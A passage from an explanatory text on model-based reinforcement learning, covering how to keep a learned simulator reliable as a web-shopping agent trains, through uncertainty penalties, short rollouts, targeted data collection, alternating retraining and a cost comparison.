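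A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The theorem requires the largest total error that any policy can collect, and a search gives only a lower bound on it, so the true maximum may be far higher. Errors that occur only in rare conditions are especially easy to miss. If a discount rule fails only in a situation that the agent meets once in 1,000 sessions, there is a 61% chance that the agent won't meet it in 500 sessions. Until the agent has met the error once, it gets no reward that would lead it there.

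The builders can measure how good their search is by planting errors, as Li, Lee and colleagues did. They might alter the simulator to give the wrong result for 20 known combinations of page and action, some common and some rare, then run the search without giving it that list. If it finds 19, then finding nothing in the original simulator is meaningful evidence that errors of that kind are few. If it finds six, the search needs more sessions or a better algorithm before finding nothing is strong evidence.

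## Updating the simulator as the agent changes

When a test shows that the simulator mispredicts the results of the new agent's actions, the builders can keep the agent close to the recorded data, collect broader data before training the agent, or alternate between training the agent and collecting data with it. Keeping the agent close to the recorded data needs no further access to the real environment, while alternating needs access throughout training.

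### Penalising uncertain predictions

An agent exploits the stale subtotal because training gives a reward from an unreliable prediction the same weight as one from a reliable prediction. An uncertainty penalty removes that equality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ measures how uncertain the simulator is about a state-action pair and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of simulators that the builders train on different random samples of the same log. Plentiful data forces the members to make similar predictions, and without data they tend to extrapolate differently.

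Suppose the shop trains five simulators. When the agent types a quantity, three of them update the subtotal and two leave it unchanged, so six of the ten pairs disagree and $u=0.6$. All five agree about the "Add to cart" button. In simulation, typing a quantity succeeds 95% of the time and pressing the button 80%. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalised score for typing is 0.89, and the agent still prefers typing. With $\lambda=0.5$, the score is 0.65, and the agent goes back to the button.

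*MOPO* (2020) trains a policy on this penalised reward and proves a guarantee for it. Let $U(\pi)$ be the total uncertainty that policy $\pi$ meets in a simulated rollout, and suppose that $\lambda U(\pi)$ is always at least as large as the gap between the policy's real and simulated values. The penalised value $\tilde V^{\pi}=\hat V^{\pi}-\lambda U(\pi)$ then never exceeds the real value. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest penalised value, then for any other policy $\pi$,

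$$V^{\hat\pi}\;\ge\;\tilde V^{\hat\pi}\;\ge\;\tilde V^{\pi}\;\ge\;V^{\pi}-2\lambda U(\pi).$$

The loss depends only on the uncertainty of $\pi$. The simulator can have a very large error on another policy in the class without increasing the loss, as long as $u$ is large where the error occurs. The resulting policy is therefore at least nearly as good as any policy that stays where the simulator is reliable.

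*MOReL* (2020) uses a threshold instead of a graded penalty. If the ensemble members' predictions for a state-action pair differ by more than the threshold, the method treats the pair as unknown and sends the rollout permanently to a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains policies for real robots by combining the graded penalty with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

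Both guarantees depend on an uncertainty measure that is large wherever the simulator is wrong, and ensemble disagreement is not certain to be. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that practical versions of MOPO use heuristics in place of a true upper bound on the error. If the five shop simulators all started from the same language model, they might all leave the subtotal unchanged, and the penalty would be zero at any $\lambda$. Disagreement also does not reveal confounding, because every member learns the same misleading pattern from the log.

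Even when a penalty works, it steers the agent away from uncertain actions that succeed on the real site. Penalties suit cases where the log already covers the agent's tasks and nobody can collect more data.

### Short rollouts from logged states

The builders can also limit how long the simulator runs. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) present MBPO, a method that starts each simulated rollout from a real recorded state and stops it after $k$ steps. It uses many short rollouts instead of a few long ones, so errors have little time to compound.

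To choose $k$, they needed to know how quickly a simulator gets worse as the policy changes. They trained a simulator on data from one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the simulator, and measured the simulator's error on every intermediate policy. The error rose as the policy moved away from the one that produced the data. With more training data, the error started lower and rose more slowly. More data from the old policy therefore helps with nearby policies, although it cannot help with an action that the old policy never takes.

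Their bound on the policy's real value shows how this affects the choice of $k$. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies' action choices in any state, and $\epsilon'$ the simulator's error under the new policy. The bound then simplifies to

$$V^{\pi}\;\ge\;V^{\text{branch}}-\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(k\,\epsilon'+\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi\right),$$

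where $V^{\text{branch}}$ is the value estimated from the short rollouts. One more simulated step adds $\epsilon'$ to the first term in the brackets and takes $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ off the second, so it improves the bound only while

$$\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon'.$$

In the two-action example, $\epsilon_\pi=0.49$ and $\epsilon'=0.305$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the best length is five steps. If the simulator's error on the new agent's actions were 2%, it would be 31 steps. The inequality also explains why, under an earlier version of Janner and colleagues' bound, the best choice was never to use the simulator. That version used $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$ for the simulator's error, where $\epsilon_m$ is the error on the old policy's data, and this sum is always larger than $\epsilon_\pi$. Measuring the error under new policies gave them a smaller and more realistic figure.

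The bound is still far too loose to predict a value. At five steps in the example, it allows the real value to be 88 below the estimate, although no value can exceed 10. The evidence for short rollouts is that MBPO learned from fewer real steps than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best methods that used no simulator.

Short rollouts do not correct errors in the first step. If the agent types a quantity on a logged cart page, the simulator shows the stale subtotal immediately. Short rollouts are also a problem for most text agents, which receive a reward only at the end of a task. A five-step rollout from the middle of a shopping session earns no reward, so the builders must either estimate the future reward from the last page separately or start the rollouts close to the checkout.

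### Whose actions to add to the log

If the real environment is available before training, the builders can fill the gaps in the log by recording more data there, but they have to choose whose actions to record. A random agent tries a wide range of actions, an expert demonstrates successful behavior, and the agent being trained produces the situations it is most likely to meet.

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these sources in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A small language model played the game and wrote down the current state and its prediction of the next one. The researchers replaced both with the true states, trained the model on this corrected text, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning in the real game. In a second version, they used random moves instead of the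 model's own.

| Data for the prediction stage | Passes through the data | Success on one attempt | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction stage | – | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Agent's own play | 1 | 29.2% | 52.7% |
| Agent's own play | 5 | 59.8% | 69.5% |
| Random moves | 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Random moves | 5 | 20.2% | 50.0% |

Training on random data left the agent worse off than having no prediction stage, but this is weak evidence about simulators. The same network that chose the agent's actions also made the predictions, and its training text included the actions, so it was also learning to imitate random moves. The random version also replaced the agent's reasoning with one fixed sentence. Either change could have hurt the agent even if the predictions were sound, and each figure comes from a single run.

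In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) found an advantage for random data. They trained a language model to write plans for Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, using three kinds of example plan. They then checked whether the model gave every legal next move a higher probability than every illegal one, and whether it could solve larger puzzles than it had trained on.

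| Training plans | Ranks all legal moves first | Reaches the goal with six blocks | Plan is legal throughout with six blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 0% | 72% |
| Random walks that never revisit a state | 36% | 53% | 53% |
| Plans from a solver | 9% | 59% | 64% |

The random walks taught the rules best but taught purposeful behaviour worst. The study tests a planner rather than a simulator, and knowing which moves are legal is only part of knowing what they do. But a simulator needs to know the rules and does not need to choose good moves, so the first column is more relevant to people building one.

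Random data rarely reaches the states that matter. If every page of the shop offers 15 actions and payment lies four particular clicks deep, a random agent gets there about once in $15^4=50{,}625$ sessions. An expert gets there every time but never presses the wrong button there. The builders must also choose how to distribute a limited number of recorded steps. Suppose they can record 4,000. Spread evenly over the 300 combinations of page and action, that is about 13 examples each, too few to rely on. Concentrating the steps on the 60 combinations that the present agent uses gives about 67 each, but leaves no new data for other combinations the agent may use later.

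A good compromise is to let a competent agent reach an interesting page and then depart from its usual choice. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) generates robot data this way. It alternates between an expert and weaker policies saved during the expert's training, and adds random changes to the actions for short periods, so the recordings include mistakes and recoveries. WorldSync's five kinds of action served a similar purpose. *From Word to World* tested logs from several language agents, but the results were too noisy to show how much variety helps. More varied data suits a simulator that many different agents will use, or one whose builders will lose access to the real environment once training begins.

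### Collecting data where the simulator fails

The builders can also let the simulator's own weak points decide what to record. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video simulator with 350 million parameters on recordings of 200 control tasks and arcade games. They use "hallucination" for output that looks plausible but does not match the environment, and they describe three kinds:

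- **Perceptual.** The network that compresses each frame redraws an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one. A new maze, for example, comes out with the walls of a maze from training.
- **Action-marginalised.** The prediction hardly changes with the action. This is the simulator that predicts what the earlier agent usually caused.
- **Scene-diverging.** A long rollout produces an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

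For each kind, Hansen and Wang designed a signal that can be computed without knowing the real outcome. The first decodes a predicted frame, compresses it again and measures the change, $u_r=\|\hat z-\text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat z))\|$, where $\hat z$ is the compressed prediction. The second measures how much the prediction keeps changing during the last stages of its generation from noise. The third repeats the prediction several times from different random noise and measures the spread of the results. Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion.

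Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality had a magnitude of about 0.80. All three tracked the same error, so they do not separate the three kinds of failure well. The sequences also came from tasks in the training set. For a text simulator, a simple equivalent of the third signal is to sample the next page several times and compare the cart's contents. The samples will also differ where the real environment is random, even if the simulator is correct.

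Their first remedy requires no new data. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%, so they continued training while sampling every task equally often. They then divided the simulator's error with shuffled actions by its error with the true ones. A ratio of 1 means that the simulator ignores the action. Continued training with equal sampling raised the ratio by 0.29. The same amount of extra training raised it by 0.02 when tasks were sampled equally only for the network that compresses frames. Equal sampling of tasks is a coarse form of the reweighted training that ADEPT does step by step.

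Their second remedy uses the round-trip signal $u_r$ as a reward for exploration. The program runs many action sequences in the simulator, picks the one with the highest signal, executes it in the real environment (the running game or physics program, not a physical robot), and repeats. They tested this on ten tasks the simulator had not been trained on, with 50 recordings per task from each source. The last column shows the score of a planner that used the simulator after training on each source. Random actions without a planner scored 0.118.

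| Extra data | Rollout quality against repeating the last frame (dB) | Error ratio with shuffled actions | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Agent stands still | +0.66 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Exploration guided by $u_r$ | +3.00 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.84 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All sources together | +4.02 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

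After training on fifty recordings per task, a simulator that had been useless at drawing the new tasks drew them fairly well. Guided exploration, which needs no expert, reached about 90% of the planning score obtained with expert or human data. The recordings in the second and third rows greatly improved the predictions, but planning got worse than with no new data. One possible reason is that an agent standing still or moving at random earns few rewards, so the simulator learns little about where they are. Each planning score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the pattern agrees with the earlier evidence that lower prediction error does not guarantee better control.

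*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) also flags bad predictions without using the true outcome. A separate network, trained on real transitions, scores how far a predicted state lies from anything that could follow the current one. In two navigation tasks, it scored a wrong prediction as farther off than a right one up to 80% of the time. The score doesn't depend on the action, so it could flag a cart with three 30-dollar lamps and a total of 60 dollars, which no action produces. It could not flag a simulator that responds to "Back" with a correctly drawn cart page, because another button leads there. The researchers suggest saving flagged cases for retraining, or adjusting the prediction immediately if retraining takes too many resources, but they tested only the adjustment.

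### Alternating between training and real runs

Data collected before training cannot contain the habits that the agent will acquire during training. Ross and Bagnell turned the control engineer's practice of testing and refitting into an algorithm with a guarantee:

1. Fit a first simulator, and find a policy that does well in it.
2. Collect new transitions in the real environment. For each one, toss a coin. On heads, take a state and action from an exploration distribution, such as an expert's recordings. On tails, run the current policy from a starting state, stop with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and keep the last transition.
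3. Add the new transitions to all those from earlier rounds.
4. Fit the simulator again to the whole collection.
5. Find a policy that does well in the new simulator, and return to step 2.

The random stopping rule in step 2 samples state-action pairs in proportion to the policy's occupancy. Keeping the old data in step 3 prevents the simulator from losing accuracy on the earlier agent's actions, which the policy may return to later.

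The gain over a fixed log comes from one term in the bound. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that training produced, $\pi'$ any policy to compare it with, and $H=\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ the multiplier from the simulation lemma. Write $E_\pi$ for the simulator's error under policy $\pi$. Applying the lemma to both policies gives

$$V^{\pi'}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+H\left(E_{\hat\pi}+E_{\pi'}\right),$$

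where $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is how far $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi'$ inside the simulator. With a fixed log, the builders know only $E_{\text{log}}$, so they have to multiply it by the concentrability coefficients of both policies:

$$V^{\pi'}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+H\left(C_{\hat\pi}+C_{\pi'}\right)E_{\text{log}}.$$

The coefficient $C_{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, since no method can guarantee matching a policy that spends its time where there is no data. The coefficient $C_{\hat\pi}$ is dangerous because it can be arbitrarily large, as training chooses $\hat\pi$ and favours regions where scarce data makes the simulator too optimistic.

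In the alternating method, half the new data comes from $\hat\pi$ itself, so the simulator's error on that data is $E_{\text{mix}}=\tfrac12E_{\text{explore}}+\tfrac12E_{\hat\pi}$. Since $E_{\pi'}\le C_{\pi'}E_{\text{explore}}$ and $C_{\pi'}$ is at least 1,

$$E_{\hat\pi}+E_{\pi'}\;\le\;C_{\pi'}\left(E_{\hat\pi}+E_{\text{explore}}\right)=2\,C_{\pi'}E_{\text{mix}},$$

and $C_{\hat\pi}$ has gone. Suppose that training leads the shop's agent to type a quantity at every step, and compare it with the earlier agent, whose own sessions serve as the exploration data. With the fixed log, the multiplier is $100+1=101$ on an error of 0.0159. With the new data, it is 2 on an error of 0.308. At first, the measured error is much larger, because the new data exposes what the log concealed. The builders can now reduce that error by training, which they could not do while it was missing from the data.

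The full guarantee holds on average over many rounds. It requires that a single simulator in the class can fit all the data well, though not necessarily perfectly, and that the fitting method does nearly as well over time as that simulator. Any one round might still produce a bad policy, so the builders should release the policy that does best in real tests, which may not be the last one.

MBPO also alternates, but much more often, and the agent takes real steps between rounds of training in the simulator. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* describes MOPO as a single round of MBPO on a fixed log.

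Levy and colleagues show that a round of updating may need little real data. They trained a simulator in a physics program, used it to plan on a real robot, and retrained it on the results. They did this for four tasks, including inserting a peg and walking on a slippery slope, and performance improved with 15 to 30 minutes of real data. They updated only the part that predicts what an action does, and froze the parts that read the camera images and estimate rewards. They argue that the reward estimates only need to rank states correctly, and that a nearly inserted peg is better than a distant one in both the physics program and the real world. A shop could keep its program for checking completed orders fixed and retrain only the page predictions, which would also prevent an update from changing what counts as success.

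The survey by Li and colleagues describes two web simulators that are updated along with their agents. DynaWeb trains the simulator and the agent in the same loop and mixes in some real expert sessions. WebEvolver alternates between training both on successful sessions and using the updated simulator to generate practice for the agent. Its agent improved past the plateau that agents reached with a fixed simulator. Training only on successful sessions carries the same risk as training on a cleaned log, because they contain few failed actions. Li and colleagues find little evidence for such joint training beyond web agents. They consider it an unsolved problem to keep a free-form language simulator accurate as an agent explores.

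A simulator can also follow the agent by depending on its policy. In the Sokoban study, the model writes its prediction in the same passage as its plan and action. Chen and colleagues therefore regard the predictions as tied to that policy, and use them to prepare the agent for reinforcement learning rather than as a simulator. ADWM, the language-agent simulator that steers its predictions towards the agent under evaluation, also depends on the policy, but less closely. Such a simulator can fit one policy well, but its builders have to recheck it after every policy change.

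### A schedule for the shop

The following schedule assumes a copy of the site that the builders can reset. The thresholds are starting points, not established standards.

1. Train the agent on about 17,000 simulated sessions, but stop early if more than 10% of its steps fall into combinations of page and action with fewer than 30 logged examples.
2. Run 400 sessions on the copy. In 200 of them, the agent works normally. In the other 200, it works up to a randomly chosen step, takes a random action, and then carries on.
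3. Before training on these sessions, have the current simulator predict every step, and record its errors by type of action. Compare the agent's real and simulated success on the same tasks.
4. Update the simulator if it is wrong on more than 5% of the agent's normal steps, or if the gap between simulated and real success has grown by more than ten percentage points since the last round. Otherwise, continue training the agent.
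5. For an update, set aside a tenth of the sessions permanently for testing and add the rest to the log. Retrain the simulator with half of every batch drawn from the sessions collected since the original log.
6. Continue from the version of the agent that has done best on the copy.

The 200 normal sessions contain about 2,000 steps, enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about one percentage point, though the margin is somewhat wider because steps in the same session resemble one another. A real success rate near 50% has a margin of error of seven points, and the change between two rounds has a margin of ten, so a lower threshold for the gap would often trigger an update by chance. The 5% limit suits short sessions, though even at that rate 40% of ten-step sessions contain an error.

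Step 5 samples the new sessions heavily because one round adds only about 4% to the log, so a simulator trained on every step equally would hardly change. Yet an agent that types a quantity half the time makes about 1,000 quantity edits in 200 sessions, as many as the original log contained in 100,000 steps.

### When real training is cheaper

Every round costs money, and at some point the builders would do better to train the agent on the copy directly. Let $c_r$ and $c_s$ be the costs of a real and a simulated session, $F_0$ the cost of the first simulator, $F$ the cost of each update, $K$ the number of rounds and $n$ the real sessions in each. If training needs $N_s$ simulated sessions or $N_r$ real ones, the simulator is cheaper when

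$$F_0+N_sc_s+K\,(n\,c_r+F)<N_r\,c_r.$$

Suppose a real session costs 10 cents and a simulated one costs 2 cents. Building the simulator costs $1,000, and each update costs $150 plus the cost of 400 new real sessions. Training takes 50,000 real sessions or, because the simulator is imperfect, 100,000 simulated ones. With six updates, training in the simulator costs $4,140 in total, compared with $5,000 for training on real sessions. The simulator is no longer cheaper if it needs more than ten updates, or if it needs six and a real session costs less than about 8 cents.

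A text game or a small program may take less compute to run than a language model that imitates it. In that case, a simulator makes sense only for situations the real program can't produce on demand. If each action instead starts a machine-learning job that takes days, 50,000 real sessions are impractical, and even 400 per round may be too many. The builders would then have to rely on penalties and short rollouts, and use their few real sessions on the actions with the highest uncertainty.

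More rounds also stop helping once the error on fresh sessions stops falling. Ross and Bagnell's bound includes the error of the best simulator in the class, which more data cannot remove. At the shop, the cause might be the discount that depends on a customer's joining date, which the simulator never receives. The builders can add the date to its input or let the site's own pricing code calculate the total. AWM, described in the survey by Li and colleagues, takes the second approach much further. It keeps the state of each simulated environment in a database and turns every tool call into a query, so the records stay consistent even when the agent does something new.
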